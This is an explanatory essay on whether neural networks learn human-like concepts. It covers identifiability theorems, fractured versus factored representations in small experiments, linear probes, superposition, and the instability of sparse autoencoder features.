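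After a rotation, size is still a direction, so someone who knew to look for it could find it. Another rearrangement turns each point around the centre by 90 degrees for every unit of distance from the centre. The cloud keeps its shape and density, but a disc of size 1 and brightness 0 moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and one of size 2 and brightness 0 moves from (2, 0) to (−2, 0). Size now follows a spiral, which no single direction tracks. Locatello and colleagues proved that any set of two or more independent continuous factors, Gaussian or not, has infinitely many rearrangements in which every new factor depends on every old one and the data look exactly the same.

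Locatello and colleagues add that learning the factors may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a learner can exploit through its built-in preferences. A learner that prefers simple rules would probably avoid the spiral, because it makes the rule for drawing discs more complicated. The rotation is harder to rule out this way, because undoing it takes only a few additions.

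They also tested six methods designed to encourage separate factors, training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images. The settings and the random starting point mattered more than the choice of method, and there seemed to be no way to pick out the good models without labels. They also did not find that models with better-separated factors needed fewer examples to learn new tasks. These were small models of simple scenes, but if this last result holds more widely, it removes one reason to expect capable systems to have separate factors.

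The theorem doesn't rule out agreement between learners, since two networks with the same built-in preferences might both settle on u₁ and u₂.

### Assumptions that restore the answer

The usual reply is that real data don't form a round cloud. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) sets out the conditions for data to determine a model's concepts. Suppose that size and brightness are each spread evenly over a range instead of following a bell curve. Their points then fill a square, and turning the axes by 45 degrees makes it a diamond. At the diamond's left and right corners, the new factor u₁ is extreme and the other, u₂, must be zero, so the two are not independent and the learner can reject them. This method works if at most one of the original factors is Gaussian and the factors combine linearly. A picture's pixels don't usually depend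 linearly on its factors, but a network's activations might.

Sparsity can also let the data determine the directions. Suppose each activation is a weighted sum of at most *s* directions from a long list, because few concepts are relevant at any one time. The activations then lie on a collection of lines, planes and similar flat pieces. If no direction in any group of 2*s* directions is a weighted sum of the others, the data determine the whole list, except for its order and the scale of each direction. Squires and Ravikumar note that sparse autoencoders as ordinarily used don't impose this second condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

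*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines sparsity with discrete latent variables. It assumes that text arises from concepts such as tense, topic and sentiment, each with a fixed set of values. It then proves that a language model's activations are approximately a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of those values if the possible next words are varied enough, the context nearly determines which values are present, and a single next word reveals little about them. The method uses sparsity to try to separate the sum into its terms. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limited data and imperfect training often break the ideal conditions, and that several sparse solutions may then fit equally well, some of them meaningless. They also define concepts as human-interpretable from the start, so their theorem may help researchers find human concepts behind a text, but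 it can't show that a network would prefer those concepts to others.

If someone dims the disc without resizing it, only one of the original factors changes, while u₁ and u₂ both change. A learner that knows each intervention affects a single factor can therefore reject the rotated pair. Data from several environments can also rule out that pair if a different factor has shifted in each. But *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) points out that if the interventions are imperfect, or miss some of the factors, the factors can't be recovered even when everything is linear.

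Real data seem to violate such assumptions easily. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested methods for recovering factors on images from a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. The five known settings that control the picture are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. One method received 60,000 images, including 10,000 for an intervention on each setting, as its theory requires. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery, it scored 0.285 on the real images and 0.891 on simulated images of the same tunnel. The main difference was noise from the lamp and the camera, which violates the method's assumption that the same settings always give the same picture. A network trained with the right answers could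 read off all five settings from the real images, so the information was present in them. Methods from two other families also failed to recover the settings consistently.

*CausalVerse* (2025) reports a similar gap for simulated physical scenes, such as a ball on a slope. With one method, the whole learned representation predicted the true factors with an average R² of 0.97 out of 1, but the match between individual learned numbers and individual factors averaged only 0.43. Part of this gap is expected, because the method is designed to recover groups of factors rather than single ones.

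These results are about particular algorithms, so a large network trained to predict might still do better. But they show that the proofs offer little assurance when their assumptions don't hold. A system that acts on its surroundings could also carry out its own interventions, as children do when they push things off tables.

### What today's systems share with people

Locatello and colleagues' theorem applies to unlabelled data, but human text is full of labels. The phrase "a small bright disc", for example, marks size and brightness as separate properties. A language model has to track both to predict such sentences, whether or not they are the only natural way to divide up discs. This could explain much of the likeness between today's models and people without appealing to the structure of the world.

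Images also reflect human senses and choices. Cameras record roughly the wavelengths that human eyes detect, and photographers point them at things of a size and kind that people care about. Scientific data sets cover more, but scientists still choose which proteins to study and which parts of the sky to survey, and they design the instruments around their own theories. Adding more data sets therefore widens the coverage without removing the human selection. The networks also resemble one another in design and training, so agreement between two of them is not independent evidence.

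Landau and Keren make a related criticism of the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argue that networks may resemble each other without approaching a common model of reality, because large data sets might lead them to similar useful structures.

This argument weakens the evidence for convergence but isn't evidence against it. Photographs of dogs depend partly on what dogs look like, and people may have a word for dogs because dogs are easy for any observer to pick out. As long as every system learns from human records, its concepts should resemble human ones to roughly the same degree whether human concepts mainly reflect the world or human needs, senses and data.

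### Weeds, pawns and electrons

Some concepts clearly depend on what people want. A weed is a plant growing where someone doesn't want it. A dandelion is a weed in a lawn and a crop in a bed of salad leaves, and a complete botanical description of the plant wouldn't show which it was. Furniture is what people use to equip a room, so a tree stump may be furniture indoors but not in a forest. Fairness depends on human interests, and people who agree on all the facts of a case can still disagree about whether the outcome was fair.

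*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a pawn in chess. Nobody would group bits of wood, ivory and plastic under that concept without first having the game. The essay predicts that advanced AI systems will invent many such concepts for their own purposes, and that these could be as strange to us as "pawn" would be to someone who had never heard of games.

One test for this dependence is to ask whether a concept's boundary would move if people wanted different things. The boundary of "weed" would move, but that of "electron" would not, because every electron has the same charge and mass, and anyone who predicts chemical reactions must take account of both. Many everyday concepts fall in between. "Poison" depends more on human bodies than on human wishes. "Tree" describes a real way of growing, but it doesn't follow lines of descent, since an apple tree is more closely related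 to a strawberry plant than to a pine.

Even for physical concepts, usefulness depends on the scale of the prediction. Temperature is of little use for following a single molecule for a billionth of a second. An optical engineer can treat light as rays when designing a camera lens but needs waves to explain how light spreads through a very narrow slit. A system that works at scales unfamiliar to people might therefore have little use for many human concepts. Defenders of convergence can accept this and reply that once the scale is fixed, which summaries are useful no longer depends on the observer. They can similarly argue that because gardeners pull up weeds, a system that predicts which plants will disappear from a garden needs something like the concept of a weed, even if its goals have nothing to do with lawns.

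That reply seems right, but it gives the concept a narrower role. The system would have "weed" as part of its model of gardeners, but might never use it when deciding what to do with plants. Where people disagree, as they do about fairness, the system might model each person's judgements separately and have no general concept of fairness.

### Unfamiliar concepts and the case of snow

Defenders of convergence don't expect an AI to have exactly the concepts that people have now. Wentworth expects an AI's unfamiliar concepts to be mostly ones that people could use once they encountered them, just as people who have never seen snow can use the concept once they see it. He expects this to hold at least until the hardware is so large that some concepts won't fit in a human brain.

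Snow is an easy case because anyone can see and touch it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a hypothetical modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with some electronics and tries to explain how they work. People then had much the same brains as people now, so they could presumably have learned the physics, but only after years of study. A concept can therefore be within human reach in Wentworth's sense and still be unrecognisable to someone inspecting a network. The essay also points out that advanced concepts may take a lot of computation to develop but then make hard problems easy, which would give a capable system a reason to adopt them.

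The two views differ most clearly over a system that learns from little human data. One example would be a network that predicts the readings of infrared, moisture and chemical sensors in a garden, and has never received text or photographs. If concepts reflect the structure of the world, the network should develop parts that represent temperature, rain and probably individual plants, since each of these affects many readings at once. Any concepts it forms that humans lack should be ones a gardener could learn. If human concepts mostly reflect human senses and purposes, the network's parts should depend on its own sensors and task. It might track patches of damp soil and drifting plumes of scent, with a single rose bush split among several of them.

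Neither view predicts that the network will have a concept of weeds at first, and both allow for one once a gardener starts pulling up dandelions. The lack of a plant concept would therefore be much stronger evidence about which view is right than the lack of a weed concept. A second network with cameras in the same garden would allow another test. The convergence view predicts that the two networks' concepts will grow more alike as each gets more data, while the rival view predicts that much of the difference will remain. Rougher versions of these tests are already possible with models trained on protein sequences or on games against themselves.

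## Whether training produces separate, reusable parts

Defenders of natural abstractions and their critics mostly disagree about which parts a trained network will have. A third view is that ordinary training often produces no cleanly separated parts. A network could give the right answers while its information about any one thing was scattered across unrelated pieces, and it would then contain little that could be compared with a human concept.

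### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to leave its representation fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if it splits a single concept into several disconnected pieces, as when a network counts bricks with one mechanism and apples with another. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. For example, the neurons in an image generator that change a person's hair colour might also change the foliage in the background.

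The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each capability and keeps the mechanisms from interfering with each other. Kumar and colleagues compare the two to computer code. Unified code defines each function once, while fractured code contains many pasted copies of the same logic, so a programmer who corrects one copy leaves the others wrong.

The hypothesis is about gradient descent as people usually apply it, which adjusts all the weights of a fixed network in small steps that reduce its error on one task. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent must have this result.

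### The skull and its copy

Their main evidence comes from networks so small that a person can see everything they do. Each network draws one picture, pixel by pixel. It takes a pixel's position (x, y and the distance from the centre) as input and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Colouring each position by the activation of any neuron inside the network gives an image of that neuron's entire behaviour.

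The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then made random changes to the parents' networks, altering weights and sometimes adding neurons or connections, to produce the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from, and one line of descent produced a picture of a skull. The networks started small, and nobody set an overall target.

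Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. The resulting skull looks identical to the original.

In the evolved network's neuron images, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The copy's neuron images show a patchwork of irregular, finely detailed patterns. The left and right halves of the image become symmetric only in the output, after 12 layers that make no use of the symmetry.

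The researchers also swept individual weights through a range of values and redrew the picture each time. One weight in the evolved network changes the height of the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. Sweeping the trained copy's weights distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues tried to choose sweeps that present both networks at their best, and they released all the others. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side, while the trained copy mixes the stem with the body and the colour.

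The copy might have had the same parts along rotated axes, like the colour direction in the rotated version of the cubes and spheres. To check this, Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer of the copy along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, and the images became only slightly more orderly. They also changed the weights along random directions, which is equivalent to randomly rotating the axes and then changing one weight. The evolved skull still changed in sensible, symmetric ways, and the copy still broke up. A rotation doesn't seem to explain the difference, although both checks could miss a more complicated rearrangement, like the spiral that hid the size of the discs.

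### How far one picture can stand for a large model

The skull is the small network's response to every input it was built for. Kumar and colleagues treat it as an analogy for everything a language model would say to every prompt, which is too much for anyone to inspect. The copy corresponds to a model that always answers correctly but is disordered inside. It shows that perfect behaviour doesn't guarantee an orderly representation.

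The skull experiment is weaker evidence about how often disorder occurs. The copy's training data contained a single skull, with its mouth in one position, so nothing in the data showed that the mouth could move separately from the rest. A language model's training data describes many mouths opening and closing. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, and eventually trillions. They think the network might eventually switch to a unified representation of skulls, or might just accumulate more fragments as its error falls.

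The lack of variety doesn't fully explain why the copy's inner layers didn't use the skull's symmetry. Most of the pixels on the left of the skull have a close match on the right, so the training data did contain evidence of that symmetry.

People's choices also gave the evolved network information that the copy never received. In every generation, people saw 15 variations and kept the ones they liked. A network whose random changes tended to produce coherent pictures would have had more offspring that people kept. Over many generations, this would favour networks whose weights control things that people see as separate, such as mouths and stems. Picbreeder therefore shows that a network can have human-like parts, but it is poor evidence that such parts arise without human guidance.

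Kumar and colleagues put more weight on the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything resembled a skull, and later features built on it. They also cite an experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011) that used NEAT to evolve networks with Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that having a fixed target matters more than the choice between NEAT and gradient descent. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaces the human visitors with AI models that choose among the pictures. That could help isolate the effect of human choices, but its goal is to recreate the conditions for open-ended discovery rather than the quality of Picbreeder's representations.

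*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that, on pictures of this kind, gradient descent does find solutions built from coherent parts, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection densities.

### Training a network to be more orderly

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to push gradient descent towards such solutions. They train a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, alongside the first. The organizer squeezes the first network's activations through a bottleneck of a few numbers and tries to reconstruct them. The first network then has two goals, combined in one quantity to minimise:

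total loss = error on the task + λ × the organizer's reconstruction error

The number λ sets the strength of the second goal. In one version, the organizer has to compress the complete 256-by-256-pixel image of a neuron to two numbers. A regular pattern can be reconstructed from two numbers much more accurately than an irregular one. The organizer learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best, so that the first network has to become more regular rather than the organizer adapting to its irregularities.

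Networks trained in this way to draw the Picbreeder butterfly had more symmetric neuron images than an ordinary copy. The improvement depended on the random starting weights and the settings, and the successful examples drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Patterns can also be easy to compress without being separate parts, and one of the successful networks fell short of a unified representation because it contained many near-duplicate neurons.

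The organizer had a clearer effect on arithmetic. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on division modulo 97, in which whole numbers wrap around after 96. They used half of the 9,312 possible problems for training and the rest for testing. Networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones, and the delayed jump in accuracy is called grokking. With weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small, the median run needed 98,000 training steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. Adding an organizer reduced this to between 8,000 and 48,000 steps, depending on the version. Without weight decay, the fastest version reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, a factor of 114.

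However, without weight decay, two of the eight runs with the fastest version never reached 99%, and neither did seven of the eight with another version. The step counts also leave out the extra computation for the organizer. In two of the four set-ups with weight decay, an organizer with fixed random weights still made grokking two to three times faster, so part of the gain seems to come from restricting activations to a few dimensions. The experiment links more compressible activations to faster generalisation but doesn't show that the network developed a separate part for each concept.

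### Five processes hidden in one stream

The best evidence that ordinary training produces separate parts comes from Shai and colleagues' experiment with five hidden processes. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Each combination of five symbols becomes a single token, an item in the network's vocabulary, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one that marks the start of a sequence. A token's number doesn't reveal which symbols it combines, so a transformer trained to predict the next token can discover the five processes only from patterns in the sequences.

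To predict well, the network has to track how likely each process is to be in each of its hidden states. A case with two processes, each with states A and B, shows the two ways to do this. Let p be the probability that the first process is in state A, and q the probability that the second is. If the processes are independent given the tokens so far, the joint representation lists the probabilities of AA, AB, BA and BB:

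(pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q))

These four numbers add up to 1, so a general list of this kind can vary in three dimensions. The factored representation, (p, q), carries the same information in two dimensions.

Now suppose the tokens show that the two processes are in the same state, but not which one. The joint representation is (½, 0, 0, ½). The factored representation is (½, ½) for each process, the same as if nothing were known about either, so it omits the fact that they match. The joint representation is always accurate, while the factored one is smaller but accurate only if the processes are independent given the tokens seen so far.

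The trained network's 11 dimensions are close to the 10 that a factored representation of the five processes needs. A joint representation has 242 dimensions and would need about 135 of them to account for 95% of its variation. The network's layers had only 120 numbers each, so it couldn't have held the full joint representation. Networks with 480 numbers per layer are more informative, because they had plenty of room for it and also learned a factored representation.

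The processes could share dimensions even if the total is small, so Shai and colleagues ran the network on sequences in which only one process varied and the other four kept the same symbols. They subtracted the average activations for each set of fixed symbols and counted the dimensions needed to account for 95% of the remaining variation. The counts for the five processes added up to 14, and the count for all these sequences together was 12. These totals would be equal if the processes shared no directions, so the separation was close but not exact. Before training, the sum was far larger than the combined count. The angles between the two main dimensions of each process and those of the others also moved towards right angles during training, for all ten pairs of processes.

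The separation started in the table of numbers that represents each token before the first layer. Representing the symbols separately takes two dimensions for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process, or 12 in all, and the trained table had about 12 substantial dimensions. The processes didn't have to be fully independent. In another experiment, each process's behavior depended on the symbols emitted by the earlier ones, and 10 dimensions still accounted for 95% of the variation.

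### Factoring at a cost

Shai and colleagues also tested what happens when a factored representation makes predictions worse. They replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. Each token then carries information about either all five processes or none, and the network can't be sure which. If one of its five symbols is very unlikely given the earlier sequence, the whole token is probably noise, so the network should give the other four less weight too. A factored representation can't capture all the links this creates between the processes.

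At every noise level tested, from 0 to 50%, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. At high noise, they later spread into more dimensions and the predictions improved. With noise of 5% or less, the activations stayed close to the factored form throughout training.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards factored representations, even when these predict less well. Another possibility is that gradient descent learns the separate behaviour of each process first because it accounts for most of what can be predicted. The architecture also suits independent processes. A transformer's last step adds up contributions and exponentiates the result. This turns a sum of five terms into a product of five probabilities, which is the correct way to combine independent processes.

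Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a running summary, factored less sharply. In a simple recurrent network with 32 numbers per layer, 10 dimensions captured 95% of the variation, but with 64 numbers per layer it took about 16. LSTMs, a more elaborate type that controls what to remember, spread the variation over more dimensions even with 32 numbers per layer. A simple recurrent network with 256 numbers per layer still ended up much closer to the factored representation than to the joint one, though it had room for the joint one.

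*Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) gives evidence that training the recurrent connections helps a network keep its hidden variables separate. On a task that requires accumulating evidence, a fully trained recurrent network kept them separate. When only the input and output connections were trained, the network's representation looked factored after one observation but became entangled as more arrived.

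### When separate directions emerge

The researchers in those experiments chose data with independent parts. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows mathematically how the data determine whether a network develops separate directions. The objects in its data vary in shape and colour, like the cubes and spheres.

They measure what they call abstraction. Let u_red be the step in activation space from the average red cube to the average red sphere, and u_blue the same step for blue objects. The abstraction of shape is the cosine of the angle between them:

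α = (u_red · u_blue) / (|u_red| |u_blue|)

α is 1 if shape has the same direction for both colours, as in the aligned and rotated representations of the cubes and spheres. In the listed representation, which has a slot for each combination, the two steps are at right angles, so α is 0.

α affects how well a probe works on kinds of objects it wasn't trained on. Suppose a probe learns to tell cubes from spheres using only red objects, and researchers then recentre it for blue ones. If the blue cubes and spheres are four standard deviations apart, Yang and colleagues' formula gives an error rate of about 2% when α is 1, 16% when it is 0.5 and 50% when it is 0.

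In their model, the only thing that can lower α is "oddness", the property shared by blue cubes and red spheres. Let ν be the strength of oddness in a representation divided by the strength of shape. Then α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). The same ratio can describe the inputs (νₓ) and the target outputs (νᵧ). For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear rule, Yang and colleagues prove that α ends at

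α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

The table applies this formula to a few cases.

| Oddness relative to shape in the inputs (νₓ) | Oddness relative to shape in the targets (νᵧ) | Final α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.33 |

If the task is to name the shape and the colour separately, νᵧ is 0, and the network learns a single shape direction even if oddness is as prominent as shape in the inputs. It does not learn a single shape direction if the correct answers depend heavily on oddness. In this model, shape gets its own direction to the extent that it is separate in the inputs or the task. With more layers, the last hidden layer depends more on the targets and less on the inputs.

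The solution also describes how α changes during training. When the starting weights are very small and shape is the stronger signal overall, α rises almost to 1 and stays there for a long time before falling to its final value. Shape grows faster than oddness because it is the stronger signal, so this pattern requires no special preference for separate parts. It resembles the noise experiment, where networks factored first and used more dimensions later. The same network can therefore look more or less factored depending on when training stops.

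Most real networks use nonlinear rules, for which the theory is less complete. With the common ReLU rule, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the inputs matter more. Even if the task never involves oddness, α reaches 1 only when oddness is no stronger than shape in the inputs. Yang and colleagues trained small image networks that broke several of the theory's assumptions. The main trends held, with α higher in later layers and deeper networks, and its peak lower when the starting weights were larger.

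They also tested a prediction about nonlinear rules on Google's language model Gemma 4 E2B. Their theory implies that such rules weaken abstraction, so removing one just before the measurement should increase abstraction. Abstraction increased for all 18 concepts they tried, each a translation between two languages, such as from "man" to "hombre". Probes became about one percentage point more accurate on average. This result supports their account of nonlinear rules but doesn't test how the directions formed during training.

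### Separate states and separate mechanisms

The skull and five-process experiments test different kinds of separateness, so their seemingly opposite results don't necessarily conflict. Shai and colleagues examined a network's states to see whether the activations for each process have their own dimensions. Kumar and colleagues swept weights to test a network's mechanisms, the computations that produce and use activations.

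A network can have separate states without separate mechanisms. Suppose two networks both store an object's colour on its own axis in their last layer. The first has a single circuit that detects colour. The second has one circuit for cubes and another for spheres, and both write their result to the same axis. The last layers have identical activations, so a probe for colour works equally well on both, and α is 1 in both. But if someone damages the second network's circuit for cubes, it will get the colour of cubes wrong and still get the colour of spheres right. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, makes the more general point that different internal mechanisms can agree on everything observable, including the effects of observable interventions, and still respond differently when someone edits the mechanisms.

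The network trained on Othello games may be a real example. Probes can identify which discs belong to the player about to move, but Kumar and colleagues report that researchers who studied how the network computes the board found many narrow rules. One rule assigns squares B4, C4 and D4 to the opponent, but only if B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4. A person would use one rule for capturing discs anywhere on the board.

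This distinction doesn't fully explain the results, because the skull copy's neuron images show its states, and they look disordered too. The toy worlds also differ in how much their parts vary. The five processes vary in many combinations, and good predictions require tracking each of them. The skull's mouth never varies, and the copy can draw it perfectly without representing it separately. Applying both methods to the same network would help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could sweep the weights of a network trained on the five processes, or look for separate dimensions for mouths and eyes in one trained on many skulls.

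### What follows for large models

None of these small experiments shows how large models divide the world. Shai and colleagues think large models face extreme pressure to factor because a joint representation grows quickly. For 100 independent yes-or-no properties, a joint representation would need 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 dimensions, while a factored one would need 100. This is a strong argument against a complete joint representation, but a model has other ways to save space. It could ignore some combinations, use different shortcuts in different contexts, or let features share neurons, as in superposition. The properties of real things also depend on one another in ways that five artificial processes don't capture.

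Kumar and colleagues look for signs of fracture in the behaviour of language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers all three times they tested it. When asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 all three times. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. The researchers say it may have developed a unified procedure for adding things up, or it may have enough separate procedures to cover the common cases. Correct answers are consistent with both explanations, so testing the hypothesis requires looking inside the models.

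The evidence from more recent models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues point to orderly arrangements of activations for colours, counts and days of the week. But Gupta and colleagues found that the circle of weekdays behaves more like seven separate states, so an orderly arrangement doesn't always reflect a shared mechanism. Sheppard and colleagues also cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. They suggest that models may come close to unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and have fractured ones where data are sparse. If so, a model could have a single reusable concept of addition but only fragmented concepts for a new area of science, and researchers who tested it on familiar examples would overestimate how orderly its representations are.

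## Whether the concepts found in a network belong to it or to the method

To find out whether a large model has one concept of addition or a collection of fragments, researchers have to look for concepts in its activations. They mostly do this by training a probe to detect a concept they have chosen, training a sparse autoencoder to propose a dictionary of concepts, or studying individual neurons. All three methods find parts that people can name, but some of the concepts they find may come from each method's assumptions, or from the data, rather than from the network.

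### Probes

With a probe, the researcher supplies the concept. Suppose it is whether a sentence is about money. The researcher collects sentences, labels each one, runs the network on them and records the activations h₁, h₂, … at one layer. A linear probe turns these into a score:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the score is positive for sentences about money and negative for the rest. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. In the rotated representation of the cubes and spheres, for example, the weights (−0.71, 0.71) and the constant −0.5 give every blue object a score of about +0.5 and every red object −0.5, so a probe would find colour there.

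A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the layer, but not that the network uses it. A network that learns to tell cubes from spheres doesn't need colour, but traces of colour may survive in its layers because nothing removes them. Even an untrained network passes on much of its input, scrambled by random weights, and a probe may unscramble it. A probe's accuracy therefore means little without a null baseline, such as the accuracy of the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

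A probe may also learn a distinction itself instead of reading it from the network. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which use arbitrary labels. If a probe sorts words into nouns and verbs, they might toss a coin for each word in the vocabulary, and label every occurrence of "river" heads and every occurrence of "jump" tails. The network has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising individual words. Suppose it scores 97% on nouns and verbs and 95% on the coin tosses. It could have memorised the nouns and verbs too, so the 97% would be weak evidence that the network represents the distinction. The evidence would be much stronger if the probe scored only 60% on the coin tosses.

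Even a probe that passes a control task may have found information the network doesn't use. To learn whether the network uses a concept, researchers have to change the network's activations. They can add a multiple of the probe's direction and see whether the output changes as expected, for instance from "the dog is" to "the dog are" after a push towards the plural. Or they can remove the component along that direction and see whether the network gets worse at subject-verb agreement. The neuron that tracked the mood of Amazon reviews passed the first kind of test, because setting its value changed the mood of the generated text.

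Interventions can mislead as well. If most of the blue objects in the labelled pictures are spheres, the direction that best predicts colour will also partly track roundness, and pushing the activations along it will change both. A large push can also produce activations that never occur naturally, and the network's response may reveal little about its normal operation. When removing a direction makes no difference, the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

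A probe with good controls can show that a network has a particular human concept and uses it, but not how much else the network has, because a probe tests only for the concept researchers choose. In the Othello network, linear probes worked poorly when researchers looked for black and white discs, but well when they looked for "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent.

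### Superposition

Researchers found that many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which made neurons seem a less natural place to look for concepts that nobody had thought of. The most famous of these polysemantic neurons, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the proposal that networks represent more features than they have neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent five features by giving each its own direction in the plane of their activations, 72 degrees from the next. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, the activations measure 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the other two. A later layer that ignores anything below 0.5 will identify the right feature.

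Two features can interfere when they occur together. If they are neighbours, the later layer still detects both, since each measures 1.31 and nothing else is positive. If they aren't neighbours, they add up to a weaker version of the feature between them, which measures 0.62, while the two that are present each measure only 0.19. The later layer then detects the absent feature and misses the two present ones. This packing is therefore practical only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. If each of the five is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 2% of the cases where any are present. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions, so there is less interference.

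In the pentagon, each neuron responds to several features to different degrees, so superposition would explain polysemantic neurons. But *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. One way is for features to lie at right angles to each other but not along the neurons' axes. In the rotated representation of the cubes and spheres, for example, two neurons represent two properties, so there is no superposition, yet both neurons respond to both shape and colour.

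### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network packs its features together, a second network might be able to unpack them. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations h from one layer and computes a much longer list of non-negative numbers z, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the activations as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, with the numbers in z as the weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the quantity that training minimises as

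L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × R(z)

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises solutions that use too much of the dictionary, and α sets how heavily. In the original version R(z) is the sum of the weights. Many later versions, known as TopK, instead keep only a fixed number of the largest weights and set the rest to zero.

Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so it involves less human choice than a probe. But they do choose the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty, and they assume that the activations are sums of a few directions. The example of the cubes and spheres shows how much these decisions can matter. Suppose the network has the aligned representation, with one direction for "round" and another for "blue", so that a blue sphere has the activations (1, 1). The table compares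 three ways to rebuild these activations, with α = 0.1.

| Dictionary items used | Weights | Squared error | Sum of weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| "Round" and "blue" | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| "Blue sphere" | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.14 |

The item for "blue sphere" is the direction (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the other two. It gives the lowest loss, even though the network stores shape and colour separately. An autoencoder with room for such an item would turn a factored representation into something like the listed one, with an item for each combination. A person who read the dictionary would conclude that the network has a separate concept for blue spheres.

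The example also breaks one of Squires and Ravikumar's conditions for the data to determine the dictionary, because "blue sphere" is a weighted sum of "round" and "blue".

### Splitting and absorption

A small dictionary doesn't have room for an item for every combination, but a larger one can include more of them. A feature from a small autoencoder often splits into several more specific ones in a larger autoencoder, which researchers call feature splitting. This splitting has no obvious stopping point. A dictionary might have one item for dogs, one for each breed, or one for each breed at the start of a sentence.

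*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) also describes a less visible problem, absorption. A dictionary may contain a general item for words that start with L and a specific one for the word "lion". If the "lion" item already includes the part of the activations for an initial L, using the general item as well would only add to the penalty. The general item then responds to "lamp" and "letter" but not to "lion". Its label would seem right in nearly every example, but anyone using it to find every L word would miss the exceptions.

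Splitting and absorption suggest that the items in a dictionary aren't basic units of the network. Leask and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that features change with the size of the dictionary and that features from different dictionaries can be merged. They concluded that autoencoder features are not canonical units, meaning units that every adequate analysis would have to use. Paulo and Belrose mention a finding that a second autoencoder trained on the first one's dictionary can break its items into more specific parts.

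A defender of the method could reply that human concepts have no correct level of detail either, since the same animal can accurately be called a "fish" or a "trout". This answers the complaint about splitting fairly well, because coarse and fine dictionaries could both reflect real structure in the network. It doesn't answer the complaint about absorption, because "words that start with L, except lion" isn't a sensible category at any level of detail.

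### Different starting points

If a dictionary belongs to the network, it shouldn't depend on the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. An algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, making the overall match as close as possible. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that helps rebuild the activations. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if each of these directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its counterpart in the paired feature, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between them.

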